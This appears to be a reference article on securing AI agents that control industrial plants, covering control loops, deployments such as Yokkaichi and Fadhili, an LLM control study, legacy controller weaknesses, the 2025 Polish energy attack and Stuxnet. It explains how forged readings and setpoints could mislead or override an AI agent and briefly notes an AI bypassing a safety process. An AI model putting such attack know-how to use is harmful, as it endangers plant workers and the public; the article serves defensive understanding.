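# Security of AI agents that control industrial plants and infrastructure

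## How a plant is controlled and where an AI agent connects

Factories, refineries, waterworks and power stations run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. OT is distinct from office IT, which handles mail and accounts. For decades, OT followed rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some plants now add an AI agent, which is software that uses a trained model to decide and then act. The agent may choose a temperature, a fan speed or the position of a valve. Its security covers deliberate attacks, in which someone tampers with the agent or uses it to get into the plant, and also failures without an attacker, since a bad temperature does the same damage whatever caused it.

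*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries, gives two early examples of what can go wrong. A model can drift, meaning it loses accuracy when conditions in the plant no longer match its training data, and an AI system can bypass a safety process.

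### The example tank

In a small invented plant, an electric heater warms a tank of liquid and a thermometer measures the liquid's temperature. Operators normally keep it at 80 °C, and the batch spoils below 70 °C. The heater and thermometer both connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls valves, motors and heaters. The operators watch the tank through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and commanding many controllers. There they can also enter a setpoint, the target value that the PLC tries to hold. Engineers change the PLC's program from a computer called the engineering workstation.

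A separate safety system has its own thermometer and its own switch in the heater's power supply. At 95 °C it trips and cuts the power, whatever the normal controls are doing.

The AI agent proposes temperature setpoints to save energy. A tank loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a 20 °C room, lowering the tank from 80 °C to 74 °C reduces that difference from 60 to 54 degrees and cuts the heat loss by about a tenth. The agent has to find the hours when the factory can run with the tank at 74 °C, and bring the temperature back up before anyone needs it hotter.

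Suppose the liquid has cooled to 78 °C. The thermometer sends an electrical signal, which the PLC converts into the number 78 and subtracts from the setpoint of 80, leaving an error *e* of 2 degrees. Most controllers then apply a rule known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

heater power = Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the error accumulated over time, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains, the K values, for the tank. If Kp is 10 percent of full power per degree, a 2-degree error makes the proportional term 20 percent. Suppose the integral term has settled at 35 percent, about what the tank needs to replace its lost heat, and the temperature is momentarily steady, so the derivative term is zero. The PLC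 then sets the heater to 55 percent. The liquid warms, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle repeats, typically many times a second.

The agent works outside this loop and far more slowly. Every few minutes or hours it reads the records and proposes a target, say 74. If 74 reaches the PLC, the same calculation runs with 74 in place of 80. The formula does not check whether the target is sensible, so unless an engineer has programmed a limit, the PLC will drive the process toward 94 just as it would toward 74. The safety system does not act at 94 because its threshold is 95. It also does not act at 60, where the batch spoils, because it responds only to the dangers its designers chose.

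### The levels of a plant

Engineers commonly draw a plant as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the business computers at the top. CISA says the model is still widely accepted and lists typical uses of AI at each level. The tank's equipment fits into these levels as follows.

| Level | Equipment at the tank | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
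| 0: field devices | Thermometer, heater | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC, with the safety system beside it on separate wiring | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA screens, engineering workstation | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
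| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian (a database of past readings), the AI agent | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Orders, planning, email | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant and office data, threat detection |

In a plant that follows the model strictly, each level exchanges data only with its neighbours. Readings pass up from the thermometer to the historian, and commands pass down from the SCADA screen to the PLC. An agent at Level 3 that only reads the historian fits this arrangement easily. An agent that changes setpoints needs a command path down through Level 2 to the PLC, and if its AI model runs in a supplier's cloud, that path starts outside the plant. CISA's examples at Levels 2 and 3 include only alerts and recommendations, but several companies already let AI do more.

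Security priorities also differ between the levels. Office IT tends to put confidentiality first because its main concern is the theft of customer records or trade secrets. Plants put safety and availability first because an attacker who stops the PLC ruins a batch, and one who makes it act on false values can hurt somebody, while a thief who copies the tank's temperature log gains very little. For the same reason, CISA's guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The order of priorities also affects routine security measures. An office computer can lock out a user after a few wrong passwords or restart itself for an update, but locking an operator out of a heating tank's controls is already an incident. Confidentiality still matters in a plant because, as CISA warns, a central store of operating data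 can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect.

### Kinds of AI and degrees of authority

"AI" in a plant can mean different kinds of system. A learned optimiser takes in numbers, such as temperatures and flows, and outputs numbers, such as a setpoint. It may be a neural network that predicts energy use for each possible setting, or it may be trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and keeps those that score well. The tank's agent is of this kind. It takes no text as input, so nobody can mislead it with words, but false or unfamiliar numbers can still cause it to make errors.

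A language-model agent is built on a model that reads and writes text and can use tools to query a database, run a simulation or, if someone gives it the means, send a command. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into such models, so the same input does not always produce the same answer, which is an odd property for a controller. Commercial products of this kind have so far focused on engineering and planning work. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, announced in December that its AspenTech AVA platform can now use a process simulator and a refinery planning program at a user's request, neither of which involves moving a valve.

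AI can also come built into a vendor's equipment. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *MHI-MS Develops World's First AI-Based Corrugated Board Warp Control System* (2026) describes a control unit for cardboard-making machines, with its own sensors and AI computer, that predicts the machine settings at which each type of paper will stay flat. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa sells CENTUM, a distributed control system (DCS), which does for a whole chemical plant what the PLC and SCADA do for the tank. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI block runs inside the controller that executes the ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their screens as they would a PID loop. Le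 Fil IA publishes machine-written articles without prior human review, so this detail needs confirmation. If it is right, a plant can acquire an AI controller at Level 1 by upgrading its control system, although the function may not be switched on, and the network diagram will not show a separate AI device.

Every kind of AI system has some degree of authority over the process. With read-only authority, the tank's agent could report, for example, that the heater is using more power than it did last month, but it could not send commands. For its authority to be read-only, the connection itself must be unable to carry a command. An agent that uses an account able to write has more authority than its owners think, even if it never writes.

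An agent that can only advise shows "74 °C" on a screen, and an operator enters the number or declines it. The operator would probably catch a proposal of 94 °C. A proposal of 71 °C, one degree above the point where a small disturbance spoils the batch, is harder to catch, especially after months of good advice. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

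Write access is the ability to change a setpoint, command or control program. With write access, the agent's value of 74 goes to the PLC without a person in between, and in the worst case its value of 94 does too.

### Agents with write access

An AI system that advises operators can later be given write access, as happened at Google's data centres. From 2016 a system that Google developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without that work.

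*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the combination that uses the least energy within safety constraints the operators defined. The AI sends this choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before acting.

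The AI may change how the cooling equipment runs, but only within limits that the operators set and the local system enforces. Actions in which the model has low confidence are discarded beforehand. If the AI breaches a constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

Savings grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao explained that they had deliberately narrowed the AI's operating range, accepting smaller savings as a result, and expected to widen it as the technology matured. The limits that make such a system safe also cost money every day, so operators face continuing pressure to loosen them.

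The 2018 design seems well documented, but how much of Google's fleet the AI runs today is uncertain. Data Centre Magazine (2026) described neural networks deployed across the global fleet from 2016 with a 40 percent saving. This fits poorly with Google's own history, in which the 2016 system only advised and the 2018 system controlled several sites. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from a firm that advises data-centre operators, noted that the 40 percent figure still circulates nearly a decade later and that such savings claims are not always comparable.

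The chemical industry's best-documented case of AI control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid level in the column affects the product's quality. The plant's DCS could not hold the level steady as the weather and the supply of waste heat changed, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) took over. The algorithm first learned on a simulator, then proposed values that operators entered themselves, and then controlled the column directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. An improved version started that April, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption after it had run the column for almost a year.

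This AI sets the positions of the two valves directly, which is like the tank's agent setting the heater's power instead of giving the PLC a target. The model operates within 5 percent either side of the target level, and the plant's safety instrumentation remains in place. Staff told Yokogawa that they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS control if things go wrong.

That remedy depends on somebody noticing a problem. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. They have since grown comfortable with it. The unfamiliar moves worked well, and steam use fell by 40 percent, but operators who have learned that strange valve movements are normal may be slower to question one caused by an attacker or a fault. According to Yokogawa's undated account, the system is still in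 routine use, and Le Fil IA presents Yokkaichi as the proving ground for the AI function now standard in CENTUM.

Yokogawa (2025) later reported that several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control a more hazardous process, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so a failure here could be much more serious than an off-specification batch of butadiene. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reported that the plant's interlocks, the fixed rules that block dangerous combinations of actions, stayed fully intact. It also reported preliminary savings of 10 to 15 percent in steam and amine (the absorbing chemical) and about 5 percent in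 power. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* added that the companies were still evaluating the project in detail.

Nearly all these figures come from the firms that built or bought the systems. They cover energy and stability, and a controller can do well on both even if no one knows how it behaves when its inputs are false.

### A language model at the controls

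None of these deployments puts a language model in charge of the process. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a model control a laboratory rig at Imperial College London that was similar to the example tank. The model had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters at a setpoint while a fan constantly cooled one of them. It proposed a power for each heater, and checks then tested whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the setpoint and whether the power was within the permitted range. If a check failed, the model had to try again.

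On the physical rig, the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, against 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller. In a simulated copy of the rig, the error was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for the newer GPT-4o and 0.21 for PID. Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID, which is fair for the physical run but generous for the simulation, where GPT-3.5's error was about three times as large as PID's. On the physical rig, the checks also sent proposals back 20 times over the power limits alone.

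The model also took 34 seconds on average, and as long as 73, to choose an action for the real heaters, while they kept changing under the previous command. The simulation avoided this problem by pausing the plant while the model worked, which is impossible with a real tank.

The model also made physics errors. In one case it gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and in another it left out heat losses. Its temperature forecast was off by 0.09 degrees after 3 seconds and by 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds, while the true temperature rose by about half a degree.

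The same study also tested whether models could plan a route from a faulty state back to normal operation through a map of permitted steps. GPT-4o and its smaller version always found a valid route within five corrections. A small open model found one only 30 percent of the time on the largest maps. Several models proposed a route that had already failed, even after being told to avoid it.

Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that their rig was small and slow and had a single setpoint, and that their fault maps were abstract, without real alarms or interlocks. They also note that running the model in a commercial cloud adds unpredictable delay and dependence on a network that can fail, and that closed models may not suit plants that must audit every decision. They suggest that such agents start as non-critical advisers, and they conclude that PID remains the best choice for time-critical loops.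 Newer models than GPT-4o may well handle the physics better, but nothing in the study suggests that the delay will disappear. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test how the model responds to deliberately misleading input.

### Four views of the risk

People tend to take one of four positions on how dangerous a plant's AI agent is. The inheritance view is that the main danger is inherited exposure, meaning the routes to harm that exist with or without an agent, because an attacker who can already reach an old PLC does not need the AI. The added-risk view is that the agent brings added exposure through its updates, its suppliers and the data it reads. The containment view is that limits outside the AI, such as a range that the PLC enforces or the trip at 95 °C, can keep both kinds of harm within bounds. The defensive view is that AI can make plants safer from attack by helping defenders find weaknesses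 and intruders sooner than they could alone.

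## The inheritance view: old controllers and unpatched computers

The inheritance view rests on a short argument:

1. The agent senses and acts only through the plant's equipment.
2. That equipment often accepts data and commands from anyone who can reach it over the network.
3. The agent is therefore no more trustworthy than the equipment.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The tank's agent receives only the readings in the historian, and it can warm the tank only by getting a setpoint to the PLC. A supplier can add its own sensors, as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did for cardboard machines, but the Mitsubishi unit still relies on the machine to carry out its predicted settings.

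The conclusion sets an upper limit on the tank's security. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that nobody tampers with the tank's equipment this year and, independently, a 99 percent chance that the agent works as intended. The chance of both is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. A flawless agent would raise that only to 95 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why people who hold this view want a plant to spend money on its controllers and computers before it spends any on securing the AI. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, a factual claim about what plants have installed and how they have set it up.

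### Controllers that accept any sender

The American firm Modicon published Modbus, one of the most common protocols (message formats) for controllers, in 1979. A Modbus message names a device, an operation such as "read" or "write", a place in the device's memory and, for a write, the new value. It has no field for a password or a signature. The original messages travelled on a cable inside one plant, so anyone who could send one was already near the machine. Engineers had slow lines and very little memory, and they worried about messages arriving late or garbled. They added a checksum, a number computed from the message that reveals errors caused by electrical noise, but any sender can compute a correct one.

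Plants later sent the same messages over ordinary computer networks, which removed the protection of the cable but left the messages unchanged. Modbus still has no encryption and requires no authentication, as Comparitech noted in *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*. In February 2026 CISA published guidance based on interviews with plant operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, CISA found that the old protocols lack authentication (proof of who sent a message), integrity protection (proof that nobody altered it) and confidentiality. An intruder on the network can therefore impersonate a device, change a message in transit or issue commands.

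Controllers with these protocols stay in service for decades because replacing one is expensive and brings little visible benefit. A turbine or a boiler may run for thirty years, and its controller usually came with it. To replace the controller, somebody has to write or convert a program and test it against the real process, and the plant has to stop while they do it. The engineer who wrote the original program may have retired. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, said in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that plants cannot easily replace many of these systems, and cannot even isolate some of them without serious operational trouble.

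Many controllers have a login for their settings pages. The manufacturer or installer sets a default password, which is often the same on every unit and printed in the manual. If nobody changes it, anyone who has read the manual can log in. *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide by CISA and its partners for buyers of industrial equipment, lists default passwords among the common weaknesses of OT products, along with weak authentication and insecure old protocols. The reasons for leaving default passwords in place are understandable. One installer may look after dozens of unstaffed sites, and being locked out during a breakdown is a serious problem for a technician.

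The number of published flaws in a product is a poor measure of its risk. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that US authorities had issued only two water-related advisories on equipment from the manufacturer Unitronics. Attackers nevertheless took over at least 75 of its controllers between November 2023 and January 2024 through default or missing passwords.

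### A forged reading and a forged command

Suppose an intruder has reached the network that joins the tank's PLC to SCADA and the historian. The agent has write access and has set the tank to 74 °C.

The PLC gets the true temperature from the thermometer over a dedicated wire. It then reports that temperature over the network, where the intruder adds 6 degrees. The tank is at 74, but the agent receives 80. An agent built to correct a lasting offset will treat the tank as 6 degrees too hot and lower the setpoint to 68. The PLC then holds the liquid at 68 and the batch spoils, while the operators' screen shows 74. The agent has made no error, because 68 is the right setpoint for the number it received. The safety system does nothing, since it acts only at 95.

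Some thermometers send their readings digitally over the same network, so the false number can reach the PLC too. In that case the agent's ordinary proposal of 74 causes the damage, because the PLC holds the false reading at 74 while the liquid is actually at 68.

An agent could catch this by comparing temperature with heater power. The tank needs about 35 percent power to stay at 80 °C in a 20 °C room, or 0.58 percent for each degree of difference. At a true 74 °C it needs 31.5 percent, and at 68 °C only 28 percent. A reading of 74 °C with the heater at 28 percent is therefore suspicious, but a tank that is working normally would show the same values in a 26 °C room, so the agent also needs the room temperature. An intruder who can forge one of these numbers on the network can often forge all three. Still, the argument's conclusion is a little too strong, because an agent that compares several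 independent readings can be more reliable than any one of them, provided that the intruder has not reached them all.

An intruder can forge a command without changing the readings. The intruder sends the PLC a setpoint of 60, and a PLC that does not check the sender keeps the last value it received. The liquid is far above 60, so the PID rule turns the heater off. If the tank then cools by 5 degrees an hour, it falls below 70 after 48 minutes. An agent that sends its setpoint every five minutes would overwrite the forged value well before then, but one that sends it hourly could be up to 12 minutes too late.

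A forged command does not always have an effect. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PLCBench* that a PLC may accept a value that has no bearing on the process, or its own program may overwrite the value on a later cycle. But an intruder can keep resending the command or stop the PLC, and then the agent's setpoints have no effect.

Both forgeries work just as well on a plant without an agent, so they count as inherited exposure. A false reading misleads operators too, and a forged value of 60 overrides the 80 an operator typed. The main difference is that a puzzled operator can walk to the tank and check.

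### Why plants run outdated computers

The machines above the PLC are mostly ordinary computers running Windows. When Microsoft finds a security flaw in Windows, it publishes a patch to fix it. Attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was, so unpatched computers become easier to attack after its release. Offices install patches overnight, but plants often take months.

One reason plants delay patches is that most require a restart, and operators cannot see the process while a SCADA server restarts. A plant that runs day and night may allow this only during planned maintenance, which in some industries happens once a year or less. Another reason is that the supplier of the control system tests each patch with its own software, and may refuse to support a customer who installs one before it is approved.

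These delays add up. Suppose the factory with the tank stops for maintenance every February and August. If Microsoft publishes a patch in January and the control-system supplier approves it in March, the patch has to wait until August, seven months after attackers could first study it. Security staff are also busy. In one survey by TXOne Networks, a company that sells security products for industrial plants, each security specialist looked after roughly 50 to 200 Windows devices in 69 percent of organisations.

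Vendors eventually stop issuing patches. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025. TXOne Networks' *The Legacy OT Dilemma Part 2* (2026) reports a second survey, of 550 senior decision-makers in six European countries. Six in ten said that old Windows versions make up at least half of their OT environment, and one in six put the share above three quarters. Asked what keeps them from replacing these systems, 54 percent named compatibility with old equipment, 38 percent cost and 35 percent the risk of downtime. Just over half reported a security incident involving old Windows systems in the past year, up from 43 percent in the previous survey.

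TXOne sells protection for these machines. Its summary does not define "incident", so the 51 percent could include anything from a virus on one laptop to a halted production line. Its findings on the barriers to replacement are probably more reliable, since they match what American operators told CISA.

The amount of unsupported software may also grow quickly. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that operators should expect a glut of it in 2026. He reasons that AI will find flaws faster than suppliers can fix them, and that many suppliers will secure their current products and stop supporting older ones.

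Controllers that no longer receive support have already led to physical losses. In October 2026 attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at as many as 700 sites, mainly French supermarkets, and raised the temperature to spoil food. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*, the affected controllers included models that no longer received security updates and newer ones running outdated firmware, a device's built-in software. The attack needed no AI agent, and a forged setpoint would have the same effect on the tank.

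An agent may run on an outdated computer. An intruder who controls that computer's operating system can read and change whatever runs on it: the model, the incoming readings, any limits written into the agent's software and the outgoing setpoint. If the agent logs in to the PLC, its password is on that computer too. Using a better model doesn't prevent this, and neither does keeping the AI software up to date.

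Perhaps more often, the agent runs on a newer machine because the old ones cannot run it. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, and versions of Python released since late 2020 do not work on Windows 7. The new machine still has to get its readings from the old historian and may send its setpoints through the old SCADA server. An intruder on the historian can produce the false reading of 80 without touching the agent, and an intruder on the SCADA server can replace the agent's setpoint of 74 with any other number.

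### How much equipment is exposed

A controller is easiest to attack when it can be reached directly from the public internet. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), by Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, reports about 134,000 such industrial control hosts in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. Around 70 percent were on consumer and mobile networks. A pump house or remote well often has only a mobile connection, and its address is registered to the phone company. So a researcher who finds the controller may have no way to warn the owner, who may not know that it is reachable.

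Other counts differ widely. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* gives 19.6 million OT-related devices and services for 2024, about 150 times the Censys figure for that year, using a far wider definition. Comparitech's scan for Modbus devices found 179.

*427 or 4 Devices?* (Cheek, 2026) shows how such gaps arise. Cheek, a researcher at the security firm Flare, searched two scanning services for Modbus devices in Britain. A search for anything that answered a Modbus request returned 427 results, while a search for known product names returned 4. Both counts were correct, because a Modbus device does not have to identify itself, and nearly all of the 427 did not.

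Cheek then combined results from three scanning services and eight industrial protocols, and removed decoys, cloud-hosted simulations and one hosting company's own equipment. This left 564 reachable hosts in Britain, only 26 of them controllers. Most of the others were building-automation systems and mobile routers. All of these figures are minimums, since a scan misses devices that are offline or do not answer.

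Cheek's results show that the large headline numbers are weak evidence for the inheritance view. An exposed host is often a router or a heating panel, and sometimes a decoy, and a device that answers a request may still reject a command. But the small number of exposed controllers isn't very reassuring either, because attackers can reach controllers through an exposed router, as they did in Poland.

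### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers hit energy sites across Poland. Their aim was destruction, and they demanded no money. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer-security response teams, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power (CHP) plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, adds a smaller CHP plant that heats about 50,000 residents.

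Each wind or solar farm had a device that served as both a firewall and a VPN gateway, which gives remote staff an encrypted connection to the site. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Some of these devices also had known flaws that went unfixed for long periods. CERT Polska noted that the industry commonly reuses the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so a single stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. It could not confirm this because the attackers reset the devices, which destroyed most of the logs.

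Past the gateway, the attackers mostly logged in.

| Equipment at the farms | Weakness | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units (RTUs), which link the site to the grid company | Default login; check on new firmware missing or switched off | Corrupted firmware, endless restarting |
| Mikronika RTUs | Default login with full rights | Files deleted, device dead |
| Protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment (two cases) | Default account that the recommended set-up would have disabled | Shut down and could not restart |
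| Operators' Windows computers | Default administrator password | Data destroyed |
| Converters between serial cables and the network | Default login | Reset, password changed, address made unreachable |

The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation, although the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

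The operators' computers ran Windows 10, whose support had ended two months earlier, but the attackers came in with a password they already had. Where a computer had a different one, they tried to break it, failed, and left the machine unharmed. Changing the password protected these computers better than any patch would have. The Hitachi units needed both a settings change and a patch. Newer firmware could verify the manufacturer's signature on an update, but none of the sites had switched this on, and a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version would have let the attackers bypass the check anyway.

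An intruder was on the large CHP plant's network months before the December attack, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same intruder carried out the attack. The attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys data. It had already started on more than 100 computers when the plant's security software detected changes to decoy files and blocked it. The attackers also overwrote parts of some server disks.

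The smaller CHP plant suffered the only physical interruption. The attackers went from a wind farm through a mobile router onto a private mobile network that a grid company ran for its customers' equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the CHP plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's internal network. The attackers explored from there for a week. On the morning of 29 December they stopped three Siemens PLCs and, according to staff, locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment shut down. The operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

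The plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance that day, and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. The attackers were still in the network when the repairs began. Staff at a plant with an AI agent could also mistake an attack for an unfamiliar but innocent move by the agent, like those the staff at Yokkaichi came to accept.

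CERT Polska linked the attack to Static Tundra, a group that Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* connects to Russia's security service, the FSB. Other firms suspect Sandworm, another group with Russian links.

CERT Polska describes no AI agent at any of these sites. The attacks still support the inheritance view, because the attackers reached controllers, relays and a turbine through weaknesses that would have been there with or without an agent. An agent at the smaller CHP plant would have been sending setpoints to stopped controllers, and one managing the wind farms from a central office would have lost most of its connections in a morning. The attackers stopped and broke equipment, but they are not known to have fed anyone false readings. The attacks therefore support only half of the argument, since they show how easily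 an attacker can override an agent but give little evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead one.

### Controllers that authenticate

The second premise seems to describe old equipment. Many newer controllers can require a password before anyone changes their program, and some can also check a digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. If an intruder changes the agent's 74 to 60 on the way, the code no longer matches and the PLC discards the message. If every plant used these protections, neither forgery at the tank would succeed from an arbitrary machine on the network.

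Secure versions of the main protocols, including Modbus, have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators have adopted them. CISA concluded that the obstacles are cost, complexity and operational risk rather than a lack of technology, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security reports that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with a licence fee on top. It adds that many operators believed secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace, although a plant can sign its messages and leave them readable.

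Timing was another worry. Some messages that protect electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old processor may not be able to check a signature that fast. This seems a poor reason to leave an AI agent's commands unsigned, because the tank's agent changes the setpoint at most once every few minutes and a one-second delay would not affect the batch.

Certificates, the files that confirm that a key belongs to a device, are a harder problem because they expire. In many plants, operators look after the controllers and security staff look after the certificates, and neither group is fully responsible for renewing them. Operators feared that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message, and some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first.

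A cheaper option is to leave the old PLC in place and put a gateway in front of it that checks signatures for it. This protects the tank from forged commands that arrive from the office network, but not from those sent by a machine on the PLC's side of the gateway.

It is unclear how many controllers enforce authentication today. CISA's interviews explain why uptake is slow but don't measure it, and internet scans cover only the minority of equipment that is exposed online. A controller's age is also a poor guide to whether it is protected. The three PLCs that the attackers in Poland stopped included an S7-1500, from Siemens' newer generation, and a much older S7-300. CERT Polska does not describe how the plant had configured its protections, and the reset that restored the PLCs also erased their logs. The Hitachi units and the relays are clearer cases because both had protections that the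 installers had not used. Attackers are still interested in these controllers. In August 2026, CISA and the FBI warned of a campaign that used AI-written scripts against vulnerable Siemens S7 devices (Jones, 2026).

A signature shows which computer sent a setpoint, but not who was controlling that computer. If the tank's PLC accepts only signed setpoints, an intruder has to get onto one of the few machines that hold a valid key, and the agent's computer is one of them. That computer is easier to break into if it runs an unsupported version of Windows, and an intruder who gets in can send a setpoint of 60 with a valid signature.

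## The inheritance view: removable media and flat networks

Keeping the Polish wind and solar farms off the internet would have shut out their attackers. Engineers call complete separation from outside networks an air gap. But an air-gapped plant still has to exchange files with the outside world, and people carry them in and out.

Files move in and out of isolated plant networks mostly on removable media, meaning USB drives and, by extension, the laptops that engineers carry between networks. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives the examples of an engineer bringing in new firmware for a device and taking out its logs so that a specialist elsewhere can diagnose a fault. Windows patches go in the same way, as do project files, which hold a PLC's program and settings. Some controllers have no network connection at all, so an engineer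 has to plug a laptop directly into them.

Each crossing connects two machines that the air gap was meant to keep apart. A drive that picked up malware on an office computer can pass it to the plant computer, which is often less protected because its patches also have to arrive by hand. As an invented example, suppose people carry a drive or laptop into the tank's plant 40 times a year, and one crossing in 500 brings malware with it. The chance of at least one infection in a year is then 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 8 percent. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 24 percent of respondents named removable media as an entry point, up from 15 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026).

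### Stuxnet

The best-known attack by this route hit Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of fragile centrifuges. The Stuxnet malware spread between Windows computers until it reached the ones that engineers used to program Siemens PLCs, and then changed what those PLCs did. Because the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reasoned in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Stuxnet would have needed a removable drive to get in. They thought staff might have carried it in without knowing that their own computers were infected.

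Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, distinguished two main versions of Stuxnet. Somebody had to bring the early version to an engineer's computer directly, or pass on a USB stick with an infected project file. The later version, which a Belarusian antivirus company found in 2010, could copy itself across a trusted network and onto USB sticks. It carried stolen digital certificates, so Windows accepted it as legitimate software. Langner, a security consultant, suspected that the attackers had lost direct access to the right people and were relying on contractors. Contractors had weaker security than the plant and good reasons to connect their laptops to its most critical systems.

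Who brought in the early version is disputed. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that a Dutch engineer recruited by his country's intelligence services installed infected equipment at Natanz in 2007 (Aksunger, 2024, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). The date fits Langner's account, in which an unidentified person submitted a sample of the early version to a malware-checking service that year. But the claim that the malware arrived on a water pump is doubtful. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, could not confirm it, and Langner challenged it (SystemTek, 2024).

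The early version was built to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by taking over the PLCs of the protection system that was supposed to relieve it. Meanwhile, it fed the operators' screens and any software alarms a looped 21-second recording of normal readings. The later version could instead speed the rotors up by about a third for 15 minutes and, a month later, slow them almost to a stop. The PLCs stopped updating the speeds they reported, so a screen would have shown the old, normal values. Langner remarked that staff could probably have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

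Unlike the attack in Poland, Stuxnet shows how attackers could mislead an AI agent. An agent that took its data from the infected PLCs would have received the same normal readings as the operators and could not have heard the rotors.

The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less clear. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not prove it. Up to 10 percent of this type of centrifuge broke each year anyway, according to officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors. Nobody could confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months. Langner also accepted that the breakages could have had another cause. He believed the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges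 out slowly, and estimated that they set the programme back by two years.

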